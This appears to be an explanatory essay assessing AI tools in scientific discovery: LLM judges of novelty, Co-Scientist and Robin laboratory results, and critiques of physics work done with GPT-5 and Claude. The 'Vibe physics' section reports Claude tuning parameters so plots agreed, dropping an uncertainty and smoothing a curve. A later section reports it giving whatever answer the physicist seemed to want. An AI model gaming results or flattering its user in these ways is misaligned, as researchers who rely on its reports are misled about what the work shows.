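The group leaders who took part may not have been typical. Of the 267 whom Gu and Krenn invited, 157 did not participate. Quanta Magazine reported that one scientist, Ana Bastos, declined because she thought that producing ideas faster would make science less diverse. Krenn said that having 25 percent of the ideas be interesting was "a pretty good starting point."

Gu and Krenn also tested whether software could pick out the interesting ideas in advance, by having GPT-4o compare pairs of ideas and rank them all. Of the five it ranked highest, 46 percent interested the experts, compared with about 25 percent of all ideas. In the earlier formula, this filter's k is about 2.5 times its e. The filter is useful when a quarter of the ideas are already interesting, but it would raise a share of 1 percent to only about 2.5 percent.

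### Can a model take over the filtering?

Bao and colleagues had three LLM judges rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, using the same definitions. The judges' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, even when a judge could also see the scientist's own hypotheses. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the low agreement doesn't show that the judges were wrong. No second scientist rated them either, so it is unknown how well two experts would have agreed.

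The judges' scores also clustered just above the middle of the scale. Scientists regularly gave very low and very high marks, but the judges rarely did, even when the prompt told them to give clearly poor hypotheses a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9. A laboratory could adjust its cut-off to suit a narrow range of scores, but only if the judges ranked the hypotheses correctly. When Bao and colleagues asked which of two hypotheses was better, the judges agreed with the scientist only 53 to 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Swapping the order of the two hypotheses, or asking which was worse, often changed which one the judges favored.

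Two of the judges also rated model hypotheses alongside the authors' own, without being told who wrote them. DeepSeek R1 gave the model hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 for the model hypotheses and 4.36 for the human ones. These gaps alone don't prove that the judges were biased, because human reviewers in the earlier work by Si and colleagues also rated model ideas as more novel.

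*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compares experts with LLM judges more directly, by having both choose between the same research questions. The judges preferred questions written by models, while the experts chose those by published authors far more often than the judges did. A laboratory that uses one model to generate leads and another to select them will therefore probably let too many through.

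Older automatic measures of novelty did no better. One is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Bao and colleagues calculated it with four models from different companies. The four sets of scores correlated strongly with one another (0.84 to 0.94) but hardly at all with the scientists' ratings of novelty. Averaging the scores didn't help, because the models made much the same mistakes.

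Training a model on experts' choices worked better. Bao and colleagues built a reward model, which gives each hypothesis a score r and learns from pairs that a scientist has ranked. The formula that links the scores to the choices is

probability that the scientist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, for example, the model predicts a 69 percent chance that the scientist prefers A. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns a higher probability to the choices scientists made. On pairs not used in training, the biology version predicted the scientist's choice correctly 69 percent of the time for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability. The best existing reward models were correct close to 50 percent of the time.

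Bao and colleagues compare these results with agreement between human reviewers, using reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, most of them in computing. When one set of reviewers preferred one of two papers, a second set agreed 61 percent of the time. The reward model scored higher, but it had an easier task. It predicts how one person ranks short hypotheses about one puzzle, and it is given that person's own hypotheses. The two papers in each conference comparison usually had different reviewers, some of whom were stricter than others. So the result shows that scientists' judgements follow patterns a model can learn, but not that the model judges research better than reviewers do. A model trained this way will also learn any bias in the ratings.

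More recent AI judges do agree with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which of six AI systems had produced each one. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, and weaker judges had lower correlations, down to 0.43. The judges in the survey by Bao and colleagues were at least a year older, so their poor results don't establish a fixed limit.

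In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), LLM judges chose the same proposal as two human annotators in 77 percent of about 60 comparisons for expected impact and 72 percent for originality. Both this study and *InsightPro* are small. GPT-6 Astra also generated all 72 ideas in *InsightPro*, so that test could not show whether it rates model ideas higher than human ones. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that LLM judges and experts make different mistakes. A judge that agreed with an expert about everything could replace that expert at lower cost, but it would add nothing as a second filter.

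Experts may also respond to how an idea is presented. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals from different models, and the models whose proposals they found most specific were usually those they rated best overall. When two models were about equally strong, experts chose the longer proposal in 53 to 59 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because detail can be a sign that someone has thought an idea through.

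None of these studies measures k and e, the two rates in the formula, because nobody carried out the ideas. A laboratory can roughly estimate e from the leads it tests, since most of those that fail were bad leads the expert should have rejected. Estimating how many good leads the expert rejected is much harder. In the first example, the expert rejected 794 leads, 2 of which were good. If the laboratory tested 50 of the rejected leads at random, it would have only about a 12 percent chance of finding at least one of the good ones.

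## Who chose what in the laboratory studies

Scientists have tested leads from two AI systems in the laboratory, and *Nature* published both results on 19 May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist, first described in a preprint in February 2025, suggested drugs for leukaemia, targets for treating liver scarring, and an explanation of how certain genes spread between bacteria. Robin, from the San Francisco research group FutureHouse, suggested a drug for a common cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasise that a scientist is always involved. The successes may therefore owe as much to the people who set the problems and picked the leads as to the models.

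### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents, all running on Google's Gemini models, that generates and ranks hypotheses. The scientist starts by writing a goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, papers or data that seem useful. The system turns the goal into criteria such as novelty and feasibility, then starts the agents. One agent searches the web and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. Another reviews them for flaws and looks for earlier papers that already contain the idea. A third ranks the hypotheses through a tournament. A fourth combines or simplifies the leading hypotheses to make new ones, which also enter the tournament. The scientist can revise the goal, criticise hypotheses or add new ones during the run, and chooses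 from the ranking at the end.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In each match Gemini compares two hypotheses and picks the better one, and every new hypothesis starts with 1200 points. In the standard Elo system, hypothesis A has this expected score against hypothesis B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the match, A's rating becomes

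new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far a single match can move a rating. Suppose a new hypothesis at 1200 meets one at 1400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The newcomer's expected score is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while its opponent falls to 1376. If the favourite wins, only about 8 points change hands.

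The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. A rating of 1400 means that Gemini tends to pick that hypothesis over others in its pool. Bao and colleagues' reward model uses a formula of the same form, but with choices made by scientists instead of a model.

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. The ratings are therefore somewhat informative when a question has a known answer, but the evidence is thinner for research hypotheses. In a test based on recent biology papers, the team measured how well the reviewing agent's scores separated correct hypotheses from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result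 was 0.521, which rose to 0.597 when the agent also received a summary of recurring criticisms from the tournament. These results come from review scores, not Elo ratings, but they suggest that Gemini was much worse at judging research hypotheses than exam answers.

Ratings also rose over the course of a run, and on 15 biomedical problems they eventually overtook the ratings of experts' own best guesses. The hypotheses may have improved, or the system may have got better at writing what Gemini rates highly. In a small blind test on 11 of the problems, experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three ordinary models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

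### Human choices in each test

| Test | What people fixed beforehand | Candidates | Who made the shortlist | Tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | Disease, list of 2,300 drugs, a data filter | 30 | Oncologists | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | Disease, novelty requirement | A ranked list | Experts, from the top of the list | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
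| Leukaemia, combinations | Disease, need for drugs that reinforce each other | A ranked list | Experts | 7 combinations | 2 clearly worked in both cell lines |
| Liver scarring | Disease, type of target | A ranked list | Experts, from the top of the list | 3 targets | 2 reduced scarring |
| Gene transfer in bacteria | The exact puzzle, with the answer already known | A ranked list | The tournament | The group's earlier experiments | Top hypothesis matched |
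| Robin, first round | Disease | 30 drugs | A model judge | 5 drugs (10 in another account) | 1 stood out |
| Robin, second round | Disease, results of the first round | A new list | Robin and the researchers | 10 drugs | Ripasudil had the largest effect |

### Drugs for leukaemia

The leukaemia project looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People supplied the 2,300 drugs, and Co-Scientist scored pairings of a drug with a type of cancer from 1 to 5. Of about 40,700 pairings, 1,778 got a 4 or a 5. The researchers then kept only those that also did well in DepMap, a database of experiments that disable genes in cancer cells to find which ones the cells need. This filter relied on laboratory data rather than Gemini's judgement, but it was loose. It let through drugs aimed at genes that nearly every cell needs, and such drugs may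 poison healthy cells too.

Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five, favouring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Because only five drugs were tested, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

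These were also fairly safe choices. Binimetinib had already been tested in a clinical trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and had shown limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested trying it earlier in the disease.

In a harder test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave Co-Scientist neither the DepMap scores nor feedback from experts. Experts picked three drugs from the top of the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the viability of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, while a line of non-leukaemia cells needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their viability would harm the non-leukaemia cells more. The drug might therefore suit only one subtype of the disease.

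The team also tested seven drug combinations on two leukaemia cell lines for synergy, meaning a larger effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Five were clearly synergistic in one line and three in the other, but only two in both.

In the leukaemia work, an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the prompt and about three hours on the final selection. This took little of the clinician's time but had a large influence on the work, because the final selection determined which leads reached the laboratory.

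In a separate exercise, nine cancer specialists gave high marks to 78 written proposals from Co-Scientist, but another oncologist had already removed the implausible ones. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may partly explain the high marks. The oncologist rejected pamidronate, a bone drug, for example. Patients whose cancer has spread to their bones do better on it, but mainly because they have fewer fractures and other bone problems, not because it attacks the tumour. Someone without that clinical knowledge could easily mistake the better outcomes for an effect on the cancer.

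### Targets for liver scarring

In the liver project, people chose both the disease and the area of biology. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to scarring. Such changes affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein that make or read these changes: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4.

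The researchers tested drugs against all three targets on organoids, tiny pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue, while a protein called TGFβ triggered scarring. The drugs against HDACs and BRD4 prevented scarring without harming the tissue, but the drug against DNMT1 did not prevent it and was toxic. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

For comparison, Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, read the literature and chose two other epigenomic targets, but drugs against them did not reduce scarring. This is the closest any of these projects came to comparing a model's choices with an expert's, but two successes out of three for Co-Scientist and none out of two for Peltz is very little evidence. If two of the five targets work, random selection would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time.

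The comparison was also uneven. Peltz added his targets to Co-Scientist's, so he was not choosing from the same list. The team tried three drugs against BRD4 but only one against each of his targets, and a drug can fail even when its target is good.

According to a figure caption in the *Nature* paper, laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. "Tested" would be more accurate, because DNMT1 and four of the eight single leukaemia drugs failed.

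### The bacterial puzzle

The most widely admired result is also the hardest to interpret, because the scientists who set the question already knew the answer. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs), which are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. PICIs spread with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid (a shell that holds its DNA) and a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. Some PICIs make their own capsids, and the group had wondered how very different species had come to carry nearly identical islands of this kind.

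The group's experiments, which were not yet published, had shown that the islands combine their own capsids with tails from various phages, and that different tails let them enter different species. The group then gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it to explain how capsid-forming islands come to exist across bacterial species. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands interact with the tails of diverse phages and so widen their range of hosts.

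The tournament ranked this hypothesis first, so nobody had to pick it out of a long list. That makes it better evidence for the model's own ranking than the leukaemia drugs are. The experiments were also already done, so the researchers could not have tailored them to suit Co-Scientist. But this was a single question, written by people who knew the answer. They knew that the spread between species was a real puzzle with a single good explanation, and that the capsid-forming islands were the ones to ask about. Even if they gave away nothing about tails, they had already chosen and stated the problem. A group without the answer might have spent months on a version of the question that led nowhere.

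Critics objected that much of the answer had already been published. *Hijacking the Hijackers* describes PICIs travelling between different genera of bacteria in particles made of phage proteins. *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* reports almost identical islands in two species of staphylococcus, with three differences in 13,847 letters of DNA. A review, *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, notes that PICIs can use several phages as helpers. These passages concern PICIs in general, but Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that the capsid-forming islands specifically take their tails from phages.

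The reply is that the conclusion had not been published, even though the pieces had. The missing step was that the islands use tails from phages of different species, which explains how they cross from one species to another. This is fair, and Swanson could have said the same about fish oil. But it means that Co-Scientist connected published findings in response to a well-aimed question, as the older literature-based tools tried to do, rather than coming up with the mechanism from nothing. The step from "takes tails" to "takes tails from many phages" was also fairly short, because the system had been told that the islands turn up in many species.

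### Robin and the eye drug

The Robin system comes closer to letting a model make the shortlist. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Its literature-search agents went through 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. An LLM judge ranked these, and the top proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away debris. Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells do this. The judge compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs of drugs, and a statistical model similar to Elo turned its choices into a ranking.

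Experts influenced this ranking indirectly. They had compared pairs of Robin's proposals beforehand, and another model had turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, the judge's top ten then shared 7.25 drugs with the experts' top ten, where chance would give 3.3. When the judge was given the same pair twice, it made the same choice 88 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the experts and 50 percent expected by chance. The judge's consistency doesn't show that its choices were right, but the experts reversed their own choices too often to be a reliable standard for checking them.

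The researchers tested the top five treatments. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, stood out. Earlier work had shown that it could restore this clearing ability in eye cells, and Robin had found a paper on the subject. Robin then proposed a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

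*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in saying that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven." People picked the disease and designed a workflow that looks for drugs to test on cells. They used fluorescent beads instead of the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to engulf, because the beads were easier to get. They also told the data-analysis agent what kind of analysis to run, and Ghareeb and colleagues write that the agent relies heavily on prompts from experts.

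It is unclear how many drugs went into the first round, because the preprint gives five and the announcement gives ten. The preprint lists doses for 20 treatments, which would fit two rounds of ten better than a round of five followed by a round of ten. If ten is correct, one drug in ten stood out in the first round, rather than one in five.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain too. In Robin's analysis, the drug raised the cells' uptake of beads to 7.5 times the level in control cells, but a human analysis of the same data put the figure at 1.75 times. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that correction as minimal, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference. Ripasudil looked better than Y-27632, but the researchers tested ripasudil at five times the concentration (100 micromolar against 20), and they accept that a proper comparison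 would need tests at more doses.

How new the idea was depends on how narrowly you state it. Researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had examined ripasudil in the same type of eye cell and linked inflammation in those cells to macular degeneration. Robin's contribution was to propose the drug for the dry form because of its effect on clearing debris. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reported the complaint that this was obvious in retrospect. Andrew White of FutureHouse replied that such comments meant people believed the idea, and that what ultimately mattered was whether it helped patients.

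The claims became more modest between preprint and publication. The preprint's abstract called ripasudil "a novel treatment", whereas the *Nature* abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers to promising candidates that worked in laboratory cells. The *Nature* abstract also adds a second drug, KL001, which nobody has yet given to people. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns about overstatements like the preprint's, which present a lead worth testing as a discovery.

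### The missing comparison

Choosing which leads to test matters more in these projects than in mathematics, because a bad lead wastes much more time and money. AlphaEvolve could try thousands of programs overnight at roughly two cents each, so nobody needed to screen them first. The liver organoids took about three weeks to grow, and animal studies and clinical trials take far longer.

A laboratory success is also less conclusive than a mathematical one. A mathematical construction that passes a sound check needs no further test, but a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not help a patient. Binimetinib worked on some leukaemia cells at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar, yet its results in an earlier trial had been disappointing. Each promising result therefore needs another, more expensive test, and someone has to decide again which drugs are worth testing further.

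These studies show that models and experts together can produce shortlists on which a fair share of the leads work in cells, but they provide much less evidence about what either contributes alone. The bacterial hypothesis and Robin's first round are the best evidence that a model can rank leads well, though the bacterial puzzle came from people who knew the answer and Robin's judge had learned from experts' choices. In the leukaemia project, Gemini's scores, a database and a panel of oncologists all filtered the candidates. Because the laboratory tested only drugs that passed all three filters, the results don't show whether the oncologists improved a mediocre list or discarded its best drugs.

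To find out whether the experts' choices helped, a laboratory would need to test three shortlists from the same pool, one chosen by experts, one ranked highest by the model and one drawn at random. None of these projects did that. Without the random list, even a good result is hard to interpret. Suppose 12 of the 30 leukaemia candidates would have worked. Five drugs picked at random would then include at least three successes about 30 percent of the time, so the three successes among the oncologists' five picks would not show that the oncologists had helped.

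Testing all 30 drugs would be simplest. The laboratory would then know how many of the 25 rejected drugs would have worked, and could compare the oncologists' five with the tournament's top five and with every possible set of five. It would also learn how often its experts keep drugs that work and drugs that don't, which the surveys of experts could not measure. Robin's researchers tested drugs on cells in trays of 96 small wells, so 30 drugs would have been a reasonable number. A laboratory could not run the same experiment on patients, so if it wants to know whether its experts choose well, it has to find out while it is still running cheap tests on cells.

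## When the model leads the expert

The oncologists in the leukaemia project picked five drugs from a list that Co-Scientist had already ranked, so the ranking partly shaped their choice. A model can have more influence still by suggesting the research direction itself. An expert who seems to be steering may then only be approving what the model proposed. A 2025 physics paper is the best-documented example, because its author explained where the idea came from and other physicists then publicly criticised the result.

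### A research direction from GPT-5

*How useful is AI for research?* (Hsu, 2026) describes how GPT-5 suggested a project to Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, when he wasn't looking for one. Hsu was testing whether the model could understand a paper he had written in 2014. Its summary was nearly perfect, so he asked it to extend the findings to relativistic quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity. GPT-5 proposed an approach and wrote out equations for it. These equations became the core of *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), published in *Physics Letters B*.

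The paper is about whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system's state changes over time, doesn't depend on the state itself. In a nonlinear theory it does, so the forces on a particle might, for example, depend on its own average position. Steven Weinberg explored theories of this kind in 1989, and Hsu wanted to know whether they can be consistent with relativity.

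GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation, an old and fairly obscure approach. It treats a moment in time as a slice through spacetime and moves the slice forward one small patch at a time. Relativity has no preferred way of slicing. If two patches x and y are too far apart for light to pass between them, it must not matter which one moves first. Hsu's paper derives what this requires of a nonlinear theory:

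[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

Here H is the ordinary Hamiltonian at a point, N is the added nonlinear term, and [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of A and B makes no difference. The term δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x when the slice moves forward at y.

Hsu applied this condition to three nonlinear theories, and two failed. The third, a local version of Weinberg's theory, passed, assuming that operators at distant points can be applied in either order, a property called microcausality. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, so the third theory should fail too.

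Steve Hsu checked the work by having one model produce each step and another, prompted to be sceptical, look for errors. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds. Hsu also checked the paper himself, and it passed peer review.

### What the critics found

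Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first objected that the question was old. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he wrote that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows signals to travel faster than light. On a closer reading he found a worse problem, which he explains in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The condition tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is nonlinear. A theory is local if what happens at a point depends only on conditions at that point.

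| Theory | Nonlinear? | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard field theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear theory that directly couples distant points | No | No | No |
| Weinberg's theory, local version | Yes | Yes | Yes, given microcausality |
| Weinberg's theory, nonlocal version | Yes | No | No |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's theory | Yes | No | No |

The local version of Weinberg's theory satisfies Hsu's condition, yet Gisin and Polchinski ruled it out. Oppenheim illustrates their argument with two people, Alice and Bob, who share a pair of entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite. Bob's particle has an extra energy term that depends on the average value of its spin. Before any measurement that average is zero, so the term is zero too. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, the average for Bob's particle becomes −1 and the term switches on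 at once, however far away he is. Hsu's condition doesn't rule out this effect because it leaves out measurements on entangled particles.

Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, found that Hsu's argument about microcausality was wrong as well. For any starting state, nonlinear evolution still acts on the operators as an ordinary unitary transformation, which preserves microcausality, so the local theory meets the condition. Hsu had also cited his 2014 result that nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant regions, but Diósi pointed out that it applied to a nonlocal theory.

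*Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026) later gave a more general proof that such a transformation exists. By November, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) described Hsu's analysis as rebutted. The two critics disagree on one point, whether the faster-than-light signals violate relativistic invariance. Oppenheim says they do, while Diósi holds that the equations still treat every slicing alike even though causality fails.

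The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable in *AI's First Physics Paper*. Kajuri calls the idea of starting from the slicing condition neat, and thinks it might help rule out Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, which they designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. Kajuri also notes that Hsu gave GPT-5 a big hint about where to look. The model had missed a 1994 result by Torre and Varadarajan, which showed that moving quantum fields between arbitrary slices generally fails in more than two dimensions.

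Hsu replied to Oppenheim that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, so the question deserves another look. He added that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new condition, although they believe it escapes the older objection. He told Kajuri that the 1994 result concerns the accumulated change between distant slices, whereas his own condition concerns very small changes. These are reasonable defences of studying the question, but they don't support the paper's main conclusion. A linear theory can fail the same condition, so failing it doesn't show that nonlinearity is the cause.

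### Checking the steps without checking the test

Neither Oppenheim nor Diósi disputes the derivation of the condition. The mistakes were in using it as a test of nonlinearity and in the later argument about microcausality. One of the important steps was therefore wrong as well as the question, so the case is not a clean example of correct reasoning about the wrong question.

One result was a warning sign, because a theory already known to allow faster-than-light signals had passed a test meant to catch theories that conflict with relativity. That could have cast doubt on the test, but Hsu added an argument for why the theory must fail after all. The argument drew on his own earlier work and led to the conclusion he already held. Outsiders can't tell whether that made it easier for him to accept.

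Consulting more models might not have helped. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them identified the flaw until he pointed them towards it. Newer models may do better, but models tend to share mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with exam questions. Checking each step is still worthwhile, but someone also has to check whether the test gives the right answer when that answer is already known.

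This paper attracted unusual scrutiny because Hsu announced it as the first of its kind. Physicists also publish flawed tests without help from AI, so this single case can't show whether models make such errors more common.

### A calculation the physicist could do himself

In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation of the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris when electrons and positrons collide. The aim was to correct the prediction at one point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself. He allowed himself only text prompts, so he could not edit any files or paste in his own calculations.

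Within three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. In one plot it had dropped a source of uncertainty that seemed too large and then smoothed the curve. The correct plot in the final paper looked similar, so the faulty plot's appearance did not show that it was wrong.

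The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula. Schwartz didn't notice the error right away because the formula looked natural. He spent hours confirming the problem, and the model then fixed it after a short instruction.

Schwartz found other errors through standard checks in his field, such as whether the result agrees with known results in simpler limits. Claude could do these checks in about five minutes each, but it couldn't identify which ones to do. GPT and Gemini also checked its work and caught mistakes, though in a few cases all three models missed the same terms. The paper took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would normally have taken a year.

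Both physicists used several models as checkers, but Schwartz knew beforehand which conditions a correct answer had to meet. That probably helped him, although a calculation with an established method is also easier to check than a new test for theories. Because he chose the question himself, we can't tell from his account whether he would have rejected a poor question suggested by the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account.

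### How a suggestion gains influence

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. The experiment tested numerical estimates, not choices of research direction, and neither Hsu nor Schwartz measured anchoring. But Hsu received GPT-5's suggestion before he had started looking for a project, so he probably had no list of his own to compare it with.

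*Flattery* can make an expert's own opinion look like independent support. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude on a point for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want. Gemini 3 called Hsu's paper a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict when Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1, by contrast, reported that the paper contributed nothing new. Gemini's reversal may not have been flattery, because the earlier work was a good reason to change the verdict. A better test would be to raise a false objection and see whether the model agreed.

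*Fluent argument* is most dangerous outside the expert's own specialty. Hsu reports that models wasted time by suggesting sophisticated "bridges" to distant subfields. Chen and colleagues found that about half of all model ideas are bridges of some kind, and an expert often knows the research on only one side.

However, confident wording can reduce trust. UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (2026) describes a study in which 15 researchers thought aloud while using two AI tools for exploring the literature. The more confident a tool sounded, the more suspicious they became. Many then relied on whether they recognised a paper's author, which is little help in an unfamiliar field. People may be more careful than usual when a researcher is listening.

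*Effort already spent* has the least evidence behind it. An expert who has spent weeks on a question may keep defending it to avoid losing that work. Models could weaken this effect by reducing the work lost when a question is dropped. They could also strengthen it by making a project look nearly finished much sooner, as with Schwartz's 20 pages in three days. Neither physicist's account is enough to determine which effect is larger.

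### Remedies and the evidence for them

An expert can guard against anchoring by writing down some candidate questions before asking a model. This takes little time and gives the expert alternatives to compare with the model's suggestion, but it appears to be untested for research questions. In the liver project, Gary Peltz added his own targets to Co-Scientist's list instead of writing his list first, so his targets don't test this method. An expert's list will also have its own bias, because experts prefer ideas like their own.

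Experts who rank leads without knowing who or what proposed them should be less swayed by trust in the source or prejudice against it. Si and colleagues, among others, have shown that blind rating is practical, but they did not test whether it helps laboratories choose better leads. The source may also be hard to hide, since the reviewers recruited by Zhong and colleagues usually suspected when a proposal came from AI. An expert who has discussed an idea with a model already knows its source, so a colleague would have to do the blind ranking.

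Hiding the source of an idea doesn't help if reviewers miss what is wrong with it. In the acknowledgement of his journal article, Hsu says he used AI primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work. So the reviewers may not have known that the main idea came from GPT-5, and they accepted the paper.

Asking a model to argue against an idea has better evidence behind it, at least when the problem has a definite answer. Hsu cites a system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that made models repeatedly check and refine their solutions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the same models typically solved only one without it. But Hsu's sceptical checkers did not prevent the flaws in his own paper, and Schwartz had to keep telling Claude to check again because it stopped after finding one error.

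A model given a general request to find mistakes may mostly check the steps. More specific questions could help, such as whether anyone has already answered the research question, or whether a theory known to be wrong would pass the proposed test. The models recognised the flaw in Hsu's paper once Oppenheim prompted them explicitly, but he already knew what it was. No one has tested whether more specific questions help an expert who doesn't know where the flaw is.

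Experts can also withhold one requirement from the model and check whether its answer meets it. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes a search for an equation that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. People chose the question, and a fixed program scored each equation by how well it fitted the data. The researchers knew that the right equation would need sharp peaks, but they didn't tell the system. The winning equation had them, and it also explained a pattern across the whole population of neurons that earlier equations had missed. A model can't tailor its answer to an expert's expectation that it hasn't been given. However, this is a single success, and it wasn't compared with searches that had no such check.

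### Recording which choices AI shaped

Hsu does not mention in his journal article that GPT-5 proposed the paper's approach, but he says so openly in a separate article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* noticed the difference. Schwartz was more informative in his acknowledgement, where he wrote that he conceived and directed the project while Claude performed the calculations and prepared the manuscript.

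Journals ask authors whether they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices, including the choice of what to study.

Two proposals list what researchers could report. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which approaches it had suggested, or which ones the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The network offers an open protocol, TRACE, for recording these decisions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* proposes reporting which models the researchers used, for what purposes, how they verified the output and what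 human judgement they applied.

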